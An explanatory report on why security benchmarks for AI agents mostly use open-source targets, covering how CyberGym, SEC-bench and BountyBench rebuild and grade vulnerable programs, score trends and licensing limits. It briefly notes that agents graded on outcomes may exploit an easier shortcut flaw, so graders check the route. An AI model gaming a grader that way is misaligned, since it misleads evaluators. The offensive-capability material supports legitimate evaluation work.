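# Open-source targets in security benchmarks for AI agents: why they are used and what they leave out

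## What an AI agent attacks in a security benchmark, and what makes a target open source

A security benchmark for AI agents is a fixed set of attack tasks that researchers use to measure how well an AI system finds and exploits flaws in software. These measurements inform decisions about releasing models. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of what language models have achieved in vulnerability research, describes how the leading AI laboratories set thresholds of cyber capability and use them to decide which safeguards a model needs before public release.

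The target is the program or system that the agent has to attack. Most benchmarks take their targets from open-source software, whose source code is public and which anyone may copy, rebuild and redistribute under its licence. With proprietary software, also called closed-source or commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) software, the owner keeps the source private and restricts copying. Windows is one example. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* that existing benchmarks have largely overlooked proprietary software. How much this omission matters depends on what a benchmark task consists of and what being open source entails.

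### The agent and its task

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools and works in a loop, whereas a model alone returns one answer to one prompt. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent observes the current state, picks an action, carries it out and reasons about the result before picking the next. In security work, the agent might run a command, send a request to a server, or step through a program with a debugger, a tool for inspecting another program while it runs. The loop can be long. In *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 898 tasks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 289 model calls per task.

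The essay *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* finds the same four parts in most benchmarks: a target in a sandbox, some starting information, a set of tools and a grader. The sandbox is usually a container, a closed-off environment that holds a program and everything it needs to run. It confines the attack and gives every agent an identical fresh copy of the target. The starting information varies more. According to *ReproBench* (2026), some benchmarks provide source code, others provide a description of the flaw or the patch that fixed it, and others provide only a built program or a running service. In every case someone has prepared the target beforehand, so the score measures the attack but not the work of obtaining a vulnerable system.

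The agent also needs a goal that a grader can check. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues) uses 40 tasks from capture-the-flag competitions, in which contestants break into deliberately vulnerable programs to retrieve a secret string, the flag. The agent gets some local files and access to a server, and it succeeds if it submits the flag. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 flaws in real web applications and sets eight goals, among them reading a secret database table, logging in as the administrator and making the site unresponsive. A grading program running beside the application checks whether the agent has achieved any of them.

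Grading by outcome lets the agent choose its own route, including a shortcut. So in addition to requiring a flag, Wang and colleagues have a second AI agent read the record of each successful attempt and judge whether the first agent used the intended flaw or an easier one nearby.

### One flaw, found, triggered and exploited

Suppose a website lets people upload photographs and makes the thumbnails with a fictional program called PhotoShelf. Each picture file contains a caption and, near the start of the file, a number for the caption's length. PhotoShelf sets aside room for 64 characters, then copies as many characters as that number specifies without checking whether they will fit.

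To find the flaw, the agent has to notice that the comparison is missing. At this point it has only a claim, which may be wrong because another part of the program might reject long captions before they get this far. Wrong claims are common. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), an account of agents hunting for flaws in Windows drivers (programs that Windows uses to run hardware and other low-level services), reports that most of the agents' hypotheses were false positives and that a human still had to sort them.

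The agent triggers the flaw by making a picture file that declares a caption of 5,000 characters. PhotoShelf writes past the space it set aside for the caption and crashes. Such a file is a proof of concept (PoC), an input or program that triggers a vulnerability. It shows that the flaw is real and that an outsider can reach it, but the attacker gains very little because the crash only stops the thumbnails for a while.

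Exploiting the flaw means using it to gain something. An exploit for PhotoShelf could use the same mistake to make the program reveal other people's private pictures or run the attacker's commands. Operating systems and compilers include defences meant to stop an attacker from turning a crash into that kind of control, so this step can take far more work than the two before it.

The results show clear gaps between the steps. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on 15 real flaws. The agent exploited 87% of them within five attempts when it was given a description of each flaw, and 7% when it wasn't. Without the descriptions, it still identified the right flaw in a third of the cases, but it exploited only one of those. GPT-4 is long out of date and 15 cases are few, but getting from trigger to exploit was still the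 harder step in 2026. Wang and colleagues gave agents an input that already triggers the flaw, and the best performer, Claude Mythos Preview, turned 157 of the 898 into working exploits within two hours each, with standard defences switched off.

Benchmarks therefore differ in what they count as success. CyberGym, which covers 1,507 past flaws in open-source projects, counts a crash. *ExploitBench* (2026) measures 16 separate steps, from reaching the faulty code to gaining full control. Lbath and colleagues call both triggering and exploiting a flaw "validation", because either one proves the flaw is real. A claim that an agent "solved" some share of a benchmark is hard to interpret without knowing which of these events the grader counted.

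### What the agent can see, and who already knows

Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into a binary, the machine instructions that a computer executes. In PhotoShelf's source code, the mistake might appear beside a helpful name such as "caption_length" and an explanatory comment. Compilation removes variable names, comments and much of the visible structure. The compiler can record some names of functions and data alongside the program. These names are called symbols, and a stripped binary has none. An analyst without the source can still run a decompiler, which turns machine code back into approximate, readable source code. In a decompiled, stripped copy of PhotoShelf, the copying step would reappear in some form, but in a function with a made-up label and no hint that it involves captions.

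A benchmark is binary-only when the agent gets the compiled program and no source. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* notes that debug symbols exist for Microsoft's own Windows drivers but not for other makers' drivers, so even two drivers on the same computer can pose quite different problems.

In black-box testing, the agent does not have the program. It attacks a running system from outside and learns about it only from the system's responses. In the web tasks in *AgentCyberRange* (2026), for example, the agent reaches a single web service by its address. The web tasks of Zhu and colleagues are also black-box.

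PhotoShelf's flaw is a zero-day vulnerability as long as no fix for it exists. Official definitions of "zero-day" differ slightly. The *zero day attack* entry from NIST, the US standards institute, refers to previously unknown vulnerabilities, while *Zero-day (zero-hour) attack or threat* from VITA, Virginia's state IT agency, also includes known ones that lack a security fix. Once somebody discloses the flaw, it can receive an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Each entry has an identifier, called a CVE ID, which lets different parties confirm that they are discussing the same issue, according to the CVE Program's *Terminology*. People commonly call the entry itself a CVE. After PhotoShelf's developers publish a corrected version, many websites keep running the old one. On those sites, the flaw is now a one-day vulnerability, meaning that it has been disclosed or fixed but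 is still present.

Benchmark designers use "one-day" and "zero-day" more loosely. All 40 flaws in CVE-Bench are published CVEs. Zhu and colleagues give the agent the public description of the flaw in the "one-day setting" and withhold it in the "zero-day setting". Success in the zero-day setting shows that an agent can find a flaw without a hint. It is weaker evidence that the agent could find a flaw nobody has found before, particularly if the published flaw was in the model's training data.

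### Four properties under one label

ExploitGym is a fair picture of what people usually mean by open-source targets. Of its tasks, 520 come from 161 projects in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously testing open-source programs with automatically generated inputs. Another 185 concern V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and 193 the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Four properties come together in these targets:

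- The agent can read the source.
- The evaluator can rebuild any past version, including the vulnerable one, and share it with others.
- The flaws and their fixes are public. This gives the evaluator an answer key. It also creates a risk of contamination, the presence of the benchmark's code, flaws or solutions in a model's training data.
- The software belongs to a particular population: libraries that other programs build on, web applications, the Linux kernel. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) gives an idea of the supply, with over 13,000 flaws that OSS-Fuzz had found in 1,000 projects by May 2025.

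Benchmark designers can keep some of these properties and drop others. In *CyberBinGym*, Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compile programs from 53 open-source projects and give the agent only stripped binaries, so it cannot read the source code, but the other three properties remain. Black-box tests on open-source web applications have a similar effect. According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex reports a test on 34 of the CVE-Bench tasks without source code. The applications were still open source, and a model may remember public code that it cannot open during the test.

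*CWE-bench* (2026) inserts vulnerabilities into real open-source repositories to create 250 tasks, and gives the agent no diagnosis. The agent can read the source code, but the project's history contains no matching fix that a model could have memorised. Some inserted flaws may still be copies of known ones from elsewhere. Inserted flaws may also be easier or harder to spot than the ones programmers leave behind by accident.

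A target can also have almost none of the four. SRE-Bench, as Kim and colleagues describe it, uses private binaries that its makers wrote from scratch. The makers can rebuild them, but the agent has no source code, the flaws are not publicly recorded, and the programs don't belong to any population of software that people depend on.

Windows is harder to classify. Its source is private and outsiders cannot rebuild it, but Microsoft distributes its security fixes as updates. Kim and colleagues compare the binaries before and after an update to work out what it repaired and when. A proprietary target can therefore have some of the third property too.

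If an agent scores lower on a Windows driver than on a Linux library, the cause could be the missing source code, the unfamiliar software, or the absence of the answer from its training data. It is impossible to identify the cause from a comparison that changes all three at once.

### Three views of the choice

Those who defend open-source targets do so on practical grounds. Fang and colleagues left closed-source software out of their collection because vendors have typically patched it by the time a CVE appears, so they could not reproduce its flaws. Zhu and colleagues admitted only free and open-source applications, partly for transparency and reproducibility. *AgentXploit* (2026), which tests whether agents can find attack paths in other AI agents' code, requires that the vulnerable version run without proprietary infrastructure. On this view, outsiders must take the evaluator's word for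 a result they cannot rerun, and open-source projects offer a large supply of real flaws that allow tests to be rerun. This argument concerns measurement and does not assume that open-source flaws resemble all others.

Critics reply that the benchmarks measure what is convenient and miss what matters most. Kim and colleagues point out that closed-source binaries underpin much of the software industry. Wijayadi and colleagues call binary-only analysis "a distinct capability rather than a harder variant of source-code analysis", since the agent has to reconstruct a program's behaviour with tools that make mistakes. Real attackers also don't limit themselves to software that an evaluator may redistribute. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-day vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in 2025, and a benchmark meant to mirror attacks would have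 to sample from lists like that one, whatever the software's licence. These critics are making two complaints, one about which software the agent faces and one about how much of it the agent can see. Giving the agent a stripped binary of an open-source program addresses only the second.

Others think the choice matters little because the skill carries over. A missing length check is the same mistake in a proprietary program as in PhotoShelf, the debugger works the same way on both, and a decompiler recovers much of what the compiler removed. If so, results on open-source targets predict results on proprietary ones, a relation known as transfer. Some support for this view comes from the critics themselves. Kim and colleagues set ordinary coding agents on Windows kernel components without source code, and the agents found 146 distinct flaws that still crashed a Windows build released nine months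 later. This is good evidence that agents can attack proprietary binaries, but it does not show whether an agent's score on an open-source benchmark would have predicted how many flaws it found. Testing that requires running the same agents on both kinds of target and comparing the results.

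## How a vulnerable open-source program is rebuilt and an attack on it graded

To test an agent on a known flaw, an evaluator needs a working copy of the software from before the fix. Open-source projects keep their earlier versions in a public history, so anyone can retrieve the right one. Proprietary software usually has no such history, and the flawed version is hard to get once the vendor has patched it. Fang and colleagues left closed-source products out of their 2024 tests of GPT-4 for this reason.

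They also had to drop many open-source flaws because some programs depended on unlisted software, some containers no longer worked, and some CVE descriptions were too vague to act on. They kept 14 CVEs and added one attack from a 2017 academic paper. That attack, ACIDRain, exploits the way databases handle simultaneous requests, and thieves had used a form of it against a cryptocurrency exchange, causing $50 million in damage. Eight of the 15 flaws were rated "high" or "critical" in the CVE catalogue.

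GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) when given the CVE descriptions and one (7%) without them. The nine other models exploited none, even with the descriptions. The researchers judged every attempt by hand, which is manageable with 15 flaws, but in a set that small each flaw changes the score by almost seven percentage points. A larger set would give steadier scores, but building one requires an easy way to recreate old versions of programs and a way to grade attacks without a person reading each one.

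### From a fuzzer's crash to a benchmark task

CyberGym uses the records of OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service, which show how to trigger each flaw and roughly when the developers fixed it. When the service's fuzzer, the tool that generates test inputs, finds a flaw, OSS-Fuzz stores the input that caused the crash, notifies the developers, and keeps trying that input on newer versions until it no longer causes the crash.

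Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) turned these records into 1,507 tasks from 188 projects in *CyberGym*. They took 1,368 of the flaws from ARVO, an archive that stores OSS-Fuzz findings in reusable containers, and collected the other 139, which are more recent, themselves. ARVO supplies vulnerable programs that run, but it doesn't define tasks or scoring.

Suppose PhotoShelf, the picture program with the missing length check, is open source and OSS-Fuzz tests it. The fuzzer has found a file with an oversized caption that crashes PhotoShelf, and one day the file stops working. Turning this into a task takes five steps:

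1. **Find the fix.** OSS-Fuzz picks up new versions daily, so the fix must be among the last day's changes. Developers record each change as a commit. The evaluator builds the version halfway through the day's commits and tries the stored file on it. If PhotoShelf still crashes, the fix came later, and if it doesn't, the fix is already in. Each trial halves the number of candidates, so four trials are enough for 16 commits.
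2. **Build the versions before and after the fix.** The evaluator compiles both with a sanitizer, a compiler feature that adds checks wherever the program might misuse memory. A caption of 65 characters overruns PhotoShelf's space by only one, and an ordinary build might carry on as if nothing had happened. A build with a sanitizer stops at once and prints an error report.
3. **Describe the flaw.** Wang, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 reword the developers' commit message into a short description, with a median length of 24 words. For PhotoShelf, it might say that the thumbnail code copies captions without comparing their length with the available space.
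4. **Check the material.** The stored file must crash the old version and leave the new one running. The researchers also removed duplicates, commits with uninformative messages and commits whose messages covered several fixes. They checked 300 cases by hand and put the precision of the message filter at 96%.
5. **Package everything.** The agent receives the old source code, the description and a container running the old program. The grader keeps the new program, the fix and the stored file.

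The agent must then produce its own crashing file. It can submit a file, see how the program reacts, and try again. The median project has 1,117 source files and 387,491 lines of code, while the median fix changes seven lines in a single file. An earlier study that Wang, Shi and colleagues cite found that human experts took about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report.

An evaluator who has the fix and the triggering input can also make the same task harder or easier by changing how much information the agent gets. CyberGym has four levels. At Level 0 the agent gets the source code but no description of the flaw. Level 1, the standard task, adds the description. Level 2 adds a list of the functions that were running when the stored file crashed the program. Level 3 adds the fix, so the agent is like an attacker who has read a published patch and is looking for systems without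 it. GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the flaws at Level 0 and about 9% at Level 1.

### Grading with two builds

CyberGym counts a PoC only if it triggers a sanitizer error in the version before the fix and none in the version after it. A PhotoShelf file with a 5,000-character caption passes, because the old version crashes and the new one rejects the caption. A file that triggers an unrelated bug in PhotoShelf's colour handling fails, because it crashes both versions. Grading this way doesn't require an analysis of the attack or an advance description of the file.

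The rule works only if the developers fixed the flaw properly. In the 2025 experiments, agents produced 759 inputs, across 60 projects, that also crashed the repaired versions, so the check scored them all as failures. Yet 35 of these inputs still crashed the latest release of the software, and when Wang, Shi and colleagues traced the causes, they found nine previously unreported flaws. They also found 18 cases in which the agent had triggered the intended flaw but was marked wrong because the official fix was incomplete. For those tasks, they replaced the "after" version with the first one that contained a complete fix.

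They could make that correction because both versions and all the submitted files were still available to run. A one-off test against a live product would have left only a record that the attack had failed.

The check can also give credit for exploiting the wrong flaw. If the commit that fixed PhotoShelf's captions had also fixed a mistake in its date handling, an input that exploited the date mistake would pass. Removing commits that mention several fixes reduces this problem, but developers don't always mention everything they changed.

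Errors like these matter more as scores rise. The security company depthfirst reports in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that some of the remaining failures come from mismatches between the description, the patch and the stored answer, or from limits of the testing set-up. It argues that the difference between scores of 90% and 95% may therefore mean little. The company has its own evaluations to promote, but the 18 incomplete fixes make its explanation plausible.

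### The same steps on a proprietary product

Suppose another company sells FrameVault, a fictional closed-source photo program with the same missing length check. The company learns of the flaw from a researcher, fixes it in version 7.2, and publishes a CVE a week later.

The evaluator first needs version 7.1, but the company's website offers only 7.2, and customers' copies have updated automatically. The evaluator may find an old installer in somebody's archive, or may have saved one before anyone knew it would be useful, but can't count on either. If FrameVault runs only on the company's servers, no outsider ever had a copy.

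If the evaluator does find version 7.1, they must still isolate the fix. The release notes for 7.2 list "security improvements" along with a new menu and support for more cameras. Because there are no public commits, the closest available versions differ in thousands of places. An input that crashes 7.1 but not 7.2 might have triggered the caption flaw or any other mistake that the company repaired or removed between the two releases. The evaluator can still run the differential check, but a pass is much weaker evidence of which flaw the agent found. Comparing the two binaries can narrow down the possibilities, as Kim and colleagues do with Windows updates, but it takes considerable expert work.

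The evaluator can't add a sanitizer either, because that requires compiling the program from source. Some tools watch the memory use of a finished binary, but they have less information about where one variable ends and the next begins. They might not detect the overrun from the 65-character caption, and an agent that had found the flaw would then get no credit until it produced a larger one.

There is also no stored input to confirm that the task is solvable. The researcher sent a PoC to the company privately, and the CVE describes the flaw in one sentence. An evaluator who writes a new PoC from that sentence has to do the benchmark task before setting it. FrameVault is also harder to package if it needs a paid activation key, and whether the evaluator may share the package depends on licences and the law.

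FrameVault's maker could easily do all of this, since it has the source code, the commits and the researcher's PoC. It could build its own version of CyberGym and publish the scores. But other laboratories couldn't check its grading or run their agents on the same tasks unless the company let them. With open-source targets, they can do and repeat every step without the owner's help.

### What the public record adds, and how often it is enough

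OSS-Fuzz is an unusually convenient source because each of its flaws comes with an input that triggers it, which most public vulnerabilities lack. In *SEC-bench*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild ordinary CVEs automatically. They began with 38,201 entries from a public database of open-source vulnerabilities. Of these, 4,836 had adequate bug reports, and 898 of those also had a sanitizer report and a container in which to try the flaw. Part of the drop comes from the researchers' decision to cover only C and C++ programs with memory errors that sanitizers detect, so the drop overstates how many flaws are impossible to rebuild.

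A team of AI agents then worked on the 898 candidates. One agent compiled the vulnerable version for 81.7% of them. A second found or wrote a working proof of concept (PoC) for 39.4% of those, and a third prepared a fix that stopped the PoC in 69.2% of the cases that had one. This left 200 finished tasks, or 22% of the candidates, at an average cost of $0.87 each.

The old program was usually easy to compile from source, but triggering the flaw was harder. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research in which nearly 40% of disclosures had no working PoC or needed manual repair, and in which bugs with detailed instructions failed to reproduce more than half the time unless the compiler settings, library versions and operating system matched exactly. Fang and colleagues had met the same difficulties on a smaller scale. Open source makes it possible to rebuild a flaw, but doing so takes work, and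 many catalogued flaws are dropped in the process.

The public record also contains the developers' own fixes, which allow an evaluator to test defence as well as attack. In SEC-bench's second task, the agent gets the PoC and must write a patch. The patched program has to compile, and the PoC must no longer trigger the sanitizer. In 2025 the best agents solved 34% of the patching tasks and 18% of the PoC tasks. Two of the researchers inspected all 200 reference fixes by hand and found 17 that didn't work properly with the chosen version of the program, often because the developers had written the fix for a much later version.

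*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead draws on bug bounty programmes, through which many organisations pay outsiders who report flaws. It covers 25 open-source systems whose bounty reports are public, with tasks built around 40 flaws that had earned rewards of between $10 and $30,485. Unlike a severity rating, which is an estimate of how bad a flaw could be, a bounty is a sum that the affected organisation agreed to pay, so it gives some indication of what the flaw was worth to the people responsible for the software. It doesn't measure the damage an attacker could do, since a small project may have little money to offer for a serious flaw.

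The bounties allow results to be expressed in dollars. Each flaw comes with three tasks: detecting it without being told what it is, exploiting it when given the details, and patching it. OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI, running the o3 model, detected 12.5% of the flaws within three attempts, for bounties totaling $3,720. It patched 90%, worth $14,152. The same agent with the smaller o4-mini model also patched 90%, but the flaws it patched were slightly different and worth $14,422.

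BountyBench also shows that the differential check works for flaws that don't cause crashes. One of its systems is Lunary, a platform for AI developers. A logged-in user could delete another user's project because the code didn't check who owned it. A sanitizer wouldn't detect this flaw because the program runs normally. The researchers instead wrote a verifier, a small program that checks the database for the other user's project. An exploit counts if the verifier finds the project deleted in the vulnerable version and still present in the patched one.

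In the detection task, where the agent may attack anything, the grader runs the agent's exploit against several versions of the program, each with one known flaw patched. If the exploit fails only on the version that adds a missing ownership check, for example, the agent must have exploited that flaw. This identifies the flaw more precisely than a captured flag or a crashed server would.

This took a lot of manual work. Zhang and colleagues installed each system with its servers and databases, filled the databases with data, and turned each bounty hunter's instructions, which often skipped steps, into a program that ran reliably. They also wrote a patch where no official one existed. Their benchmark covers 40 flaws, compared with 1,507 in CyberGym, largely because OSS-Fuzz provides stored inputs and bounty reports don't.

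### Comparing models over time

Rebuilding an open-source target lets evaluators test every model on exactly the same program. They can also run an old model on a new test, as long as its developer still offers the model. A company's product can change between tests. If an evaluator tests one model on FrameVault 7.1 in 2025 and a newer model on FrameVault 7.3 in 2026, and the newer model finds fewer flaws, it might be worse at the task, or the company might have repaired the easy flaws in between. The evaluator can't run the newer model on 7.1 unless someone kept a working copy.

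CyberGym's scores have risen since 2025 on essentially the same flaws and programs, so easier targets can't explain the rise. In the original 2025 experiments, the best result on the full set was 17.9%, by Claude Sonnet 4. A web page also titled *CyberGym*, which summarises results for Claude models, lists 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, 67% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Claude Mythos Preview. depthfirst dates the Mythos result to April 2026 and adds that several companies now claim more than 90%. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites 84.5% for another developer's model, GLM-5.3, running in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

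Scores also depend on how much reasoning the evaluator allows. On a random subset of 300 tasks, GPT-5 scored 7.7% with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with a high setting. The software around the model matters too, though the evidence on how much is mixed. Wang, Shi and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in four agents and got similar scores from each, but the agents solved quite different tasks. Together they solved 18.4%, nearly twice what the best one managed alone. In *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem*, depthfirst reports that its own agent reached about 53% when the highest published result was around 28%. That is a vendor's account of its own product, and Opus 4.5 reached a similar score soon afterwards.

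Safeguards can distort a comparison even more. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, applies the same before-and-after check to flaws more recent than CyberGym's. In its ranking, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra comes 45th with 41%, while the much smaller Qwen 3.8 27B scores 68%. This is probably because the public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses many of the tasks, as it is unlikely to be less capable than the Qwen model. Anthropic turns off its production safeguards when it runs such tests on its own models, so its figures and an outside tester's may come from the same model under very different conditions.

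A fixed target lets an evaluator study these influences one at a time, though it doesn't remove them. For example, an evaluator can test depthfirst's explanation by running the same model in two agents on the same 1,507 tasks. The original researchers estimated that a full run costs about $3,000 in model fees, without extended reasoning, and the UK AI Security Institute's *CyberGym* package saves others from having to build the testing software. Each task changes a CyberGym score by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a gap of a few points between two models is unlikely to be luck, although results on tasks from the same project may be correlated.

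Evaluators need to check that they are using the same list of tasks. The paper that introduced ExploitGym describes 898 tasks, while Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes 869. Dividing the number of successes on one list by the total of the other would give a wrong percentage, and the lists may differ in difficulty if the discarded tasks were unusually easy or hard.

Repeatable targets also become less useful over time. Once tasks are public and fixed, developers can tune their agents to them, models may have seen the answers in training, and scores bunch together near the top. In the same document, from July 2026, Anthropic confirms that it has dropped CyberGym because the best models score at or near the maximum, making the benchmark useless for telling them apart.

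Its replacements still rely mainly on open-source programs. Of the five evaluations of cyber capability in the document, four use V8, Firefox, the Linux kernel or projects from OSS-Fuzz. The fifth, CyScenarioBench, is a private set of simulated attacks that the company Irregular built from scratch. One of the four open-source evaluations is an in-house test with about 830 starting points in 228 OSS-Fuzz projects. The agent gets a fully patched version and no hint, and must find a flaw itself. Because there is no known fix to compare against, Anthropic grades how much control the agent gains over the program, from 0.2 for a crash to 1.0 for taking over what the program does next.

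On this scale, Claude Opus 5 had at least some success on 79.4% of the targets and the stronger Claude Mythos 5 on 80%, but Mythos 5 earned the top grade on 13 targets and Opus 5 on four. A benchmark that counted only crashes would not have shown that difference, even though the programs came from the same public supply as CyberGym's.

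## Who may obtain, attack and share a target

An evaluator who finds an old copy of FrameVault, the fictional closed-source photo program, may still lack permission to use it in a benchmark. A benchmark involves running many copies, often taking the program apart, and giving the finished tasks to other laboratories. An open-source licence lets anyone who downloads the software do all of this. Proprietary software comes with more restrictions, some of which forbid the test itself, while others only prevent the evaluator from sharing the target or publishing the score.

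### What an open licence allows

The benchmark in *AgentXploit* includes only targets that run "without proprietary infrastructure", which excludes any flaw, however serious, that appears only when a program connects to a company's private servers. A flaw must also allow concrete harm, such as unauthorised access to files, that a separate program can confirm. The 72 flaws that qualified come from 12 open-source projects.

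The researchers ran every task three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 864 attacks on isolated copies of the targets. With open-source software, evaluators pay only for the computing time that extra copies use. If FrameVault's maker charged $50 for each copy running at once, running 100 attacks in parallel would cost $5,000. That could deter a small university group, but model fees can be much larger. Kim and colleagues spent about $53,500 on model fees in their Windows experiments. The permissions that come with open-source software are therefore a stronger reason to use it than its price.

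One of those permissions is to change the program. *AgentXploit* renamed functions and variables, deleted comments and moved files in 20 of the tasks, leaving the flaws intact, to see whether its agents relied on recognising familiar code. *MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 13 open-source Android apps and checked the apps' licences, all of which allow people to redistribute modified copies, decompile the app and probe it for vulnerabilities.

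Permission to redistribute a target lets benchmark developers publish the whole task for others to inspect. *CyberGym-E2E* includes the data, testing software and containers for every step of the evaluation of its 920 tasks. Anyone who suspects that agents fail a task because it is broken can open the container and check. The agents are harder to share. The *AgentXploit* experiments used a model that OpenAI hosts and can change at any time, so the researchers expect that others can rebuild the targets exactly but reproduce the scores only approximately.

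Publicly visible code doesn't always come with these permissions. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting malicious add-ons for AI agents, draws on 13 sources and does not treat a public repository as permission to redistribute its contents. Where a source's terms are restrictive, the benchmark may provide only a file's description and digital fingerprint, or a tool that fetches the file from its original location. Licences also vary among projects that people loosely call open source. Zhang, Ji and colleagues list Composio, a project in BountyBench, under the Elastic License 2.0. That licence allows copying and modification, so an evaluator may share a container that includes Composio, but no one may offer the software to others as a hosted service.

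### What licences and copyright law forbid

The table shows how the main rules affect an outsider who wants to use a proprietary program as a target.

| Rule | Running the test | Sharing the target | Publishing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence term against reverse engineering | Forbids decompiling unless the law overrides the term; leaves ordinary use alone | No separate effect | No separate effect |
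| Licence term against copying | Limits the number of copies | Forbids it | No effect |
| "DeWitt clause" on benchmarks | Usually allows it | No effect | Forbids it without the owner's consent |
| US ban on bypassing access controls | Forbids the bypass, with an exemption for good-faith security research | Forbids supplying tools for the bypass | No direct effect |
| EU Software Directive | Protects testing a running program; protects decompiling only for narrow purposes | Leaves the owner in control | No direct effect |
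| Bounty terms and safe harbours | Permit it within stated limits | Rarely permit it | Often delay it until a fix is out |

Microsoft's Windows licence (2024) contains the first two restrictions. Each licence covers one running instance, on a physical or virtual machine. The user may make one backup but may not otherwise copy or publish the software, bypass its activation, or work around its technical limits. The terms also prohibit reverse engineering, decompiling and disassembly, except where the law or the licence of an included open-source component permits them.

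An agent that feeds unusual files to Windows and waits for a crash is less likely to breach these terms than one that opens a Windows driver in a decompiler. Sharing is the clearest problem, because an evaluator who published a virtual machine with Windows installed, as *CyberGym-E2E* does with its containers, would be distributing copies without permission. Running costs would also rise, because Kim and colleagues' design needs two virtual machines for every attempt, each with its own licence. Organisations that buy Windows in bulk have separate agreements, which replace these terms and may be less restrictive.

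An evaluator can avoid the ban on copying by sharing everything except the target. Other laboratories would get the scripts, the grader and the exact version number, and would supply their own licensed copies of Windows. *MaliciousSkillBench* handles restricted files the same way. This approach works only while the right version remains available, and under its licence, Microsoft has no obligation to supply earlier versions.

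Countries differ in how far their law overrides a ban on reverse engineering. A related Windows licence that Microsoft publishes for Ireland makes an explicit exception for "mandatory rights under local or EU copyright law". These rights come mainly from the EU Software Directive of 2009. Article 5 lets a lawful user observe, study and test a program while running it in ways the licence already allows, and Article 8 voids any contract term that takes this right away. Article 6 permits decompiling a program when this is indispensable for making another program work with it, but bars the user from using what they learn for other purposes.

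Article 6 allows decompilation to make programs work together, so it is little help to a benchmark that measures an AI agent's hacking skill. In *Top System v Belgium* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a lawful purchaser may also decompile a program to correct errors that affect its operation. A FrameVault customer who has an agent decompile the program to repair a flaw might rely on that ruling, but an evaluator who does so to obtain a score has a weaker claim.

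Whatever the licence, section 1201 of the US copyright code also forbids people to bypass technical measures that control access to a protected work, such as encryption or a licence check. It does not affect a program that anyone can open in a decompiler without bypassing such a measure. But if FrameVault's code is encrypted, the evaluator needs an exemption.

The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions for three years at a time and renewed the one for security research in October 2024. That exemption covers good-faith testing on a lawfully acquired device, or on a computer whose owner has agreed. The researcher must work in a setting designed to avoid harm to the public and must use the findings primarily to improve security. A sealed laboratory test whose findings go to the vendor could meet these conditions. It is less clear whether a test would meet them if its main purpose is to rank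 AI models and nobody tells the vendor what the agents found.

The exemption applies only to the act of bypassing the protection. It does not let the evaluator distribute a tool for doing so, so one laboratory might lawfully run the test but be unable to give others what they need to repeat it. It also does not protect the evaluator from a claim for breach of the licence. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), a US federal appeals court enforced a licence term that banned reverse engineering and rejected the argument that copyright law overrode it.

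### When the owner controls publication

A DeWitt clause lets customers test a product but forbids them to publish the results without the owner's approval. It is named after the computer scientist David DeWitt, who measured the speed of several databases with two colleagues in the early 1980s and found Oracle's very slow. DeWitt told eWeek that Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, rang his department chair and demanded DeWitt's dismissal. The university kept him. Oracle then changed its licence to prohibit publishing benchmarks, and other database companies copied the clause, according to Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021). The blog post *Don't Publish Database Benchmark Results* (2021) notes that the clause appears even in the licences of free trial versions.

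The clause has already obstructed security work. The presentation *Vendor Truth Serum* describes a US Department of Homeland Security project called SWAMP, which was meant to show the public which kinds of flaws security tools could detect. Users could then have chosen the combination of tools that detected the most kinds. DeWitt clauses in the tools' licences prevented the project from sharing this information. In a submission to NIST, the University of Wisconsin-Madison complained that customers "must blindly accept the producers' assurances" about such tools. Some of the damage leaves no trace because, as *The DeWitt clause's censorship should be illegal* points out, many researchers never start a study they can't publish.

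A clause written for speed tests might not cover an AI agent's attack. But if an agent finds three flaws in FrameVault within two hours, the result measures the agent and also reflects badly on FrameVault, so a cautious university lawyer might advise against publishing it. The evaluator could call the product "Program A" instead, but then readers couldn't judge how difficult the target was, and other laboratories couldn't repeat the test.

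Some owners have relaxed or dropped the clause. *Vendor Truth Serum* quotes a Microsoft licence for .NET components that allows customers to publish benchmark results if they also disclose the test dates and everything needed to repeat the tests. Another Microsoft licence makes users waive any stricter limits on benchmarking in the terms of their own software, and Databricks has removed its clause. The law has also limited such terms. In 2003, a New York court barred the maker of McAfee antivirus software from using such a clause because its wording misled customers. A 2016 federal law voids terms in standard consumer contracts that forbid reviews, and *Vendor Truth Serum* proposes a similar law for benchmarks. Until one exists, the presentation concludes, researchers are bound by even a bad contract.

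### Services that run on someone else's computers

Suppose FrameVault's maker also runs a website where customers store their pictures. An evaluator can't download the website, so the agent would have to attack the company's own servers. A proof of concept that crashes the program could take the site down for everyone, and a successful exploit might expose a customer's pictures. The evaluator also can't restore the site to its original state after each attempt.

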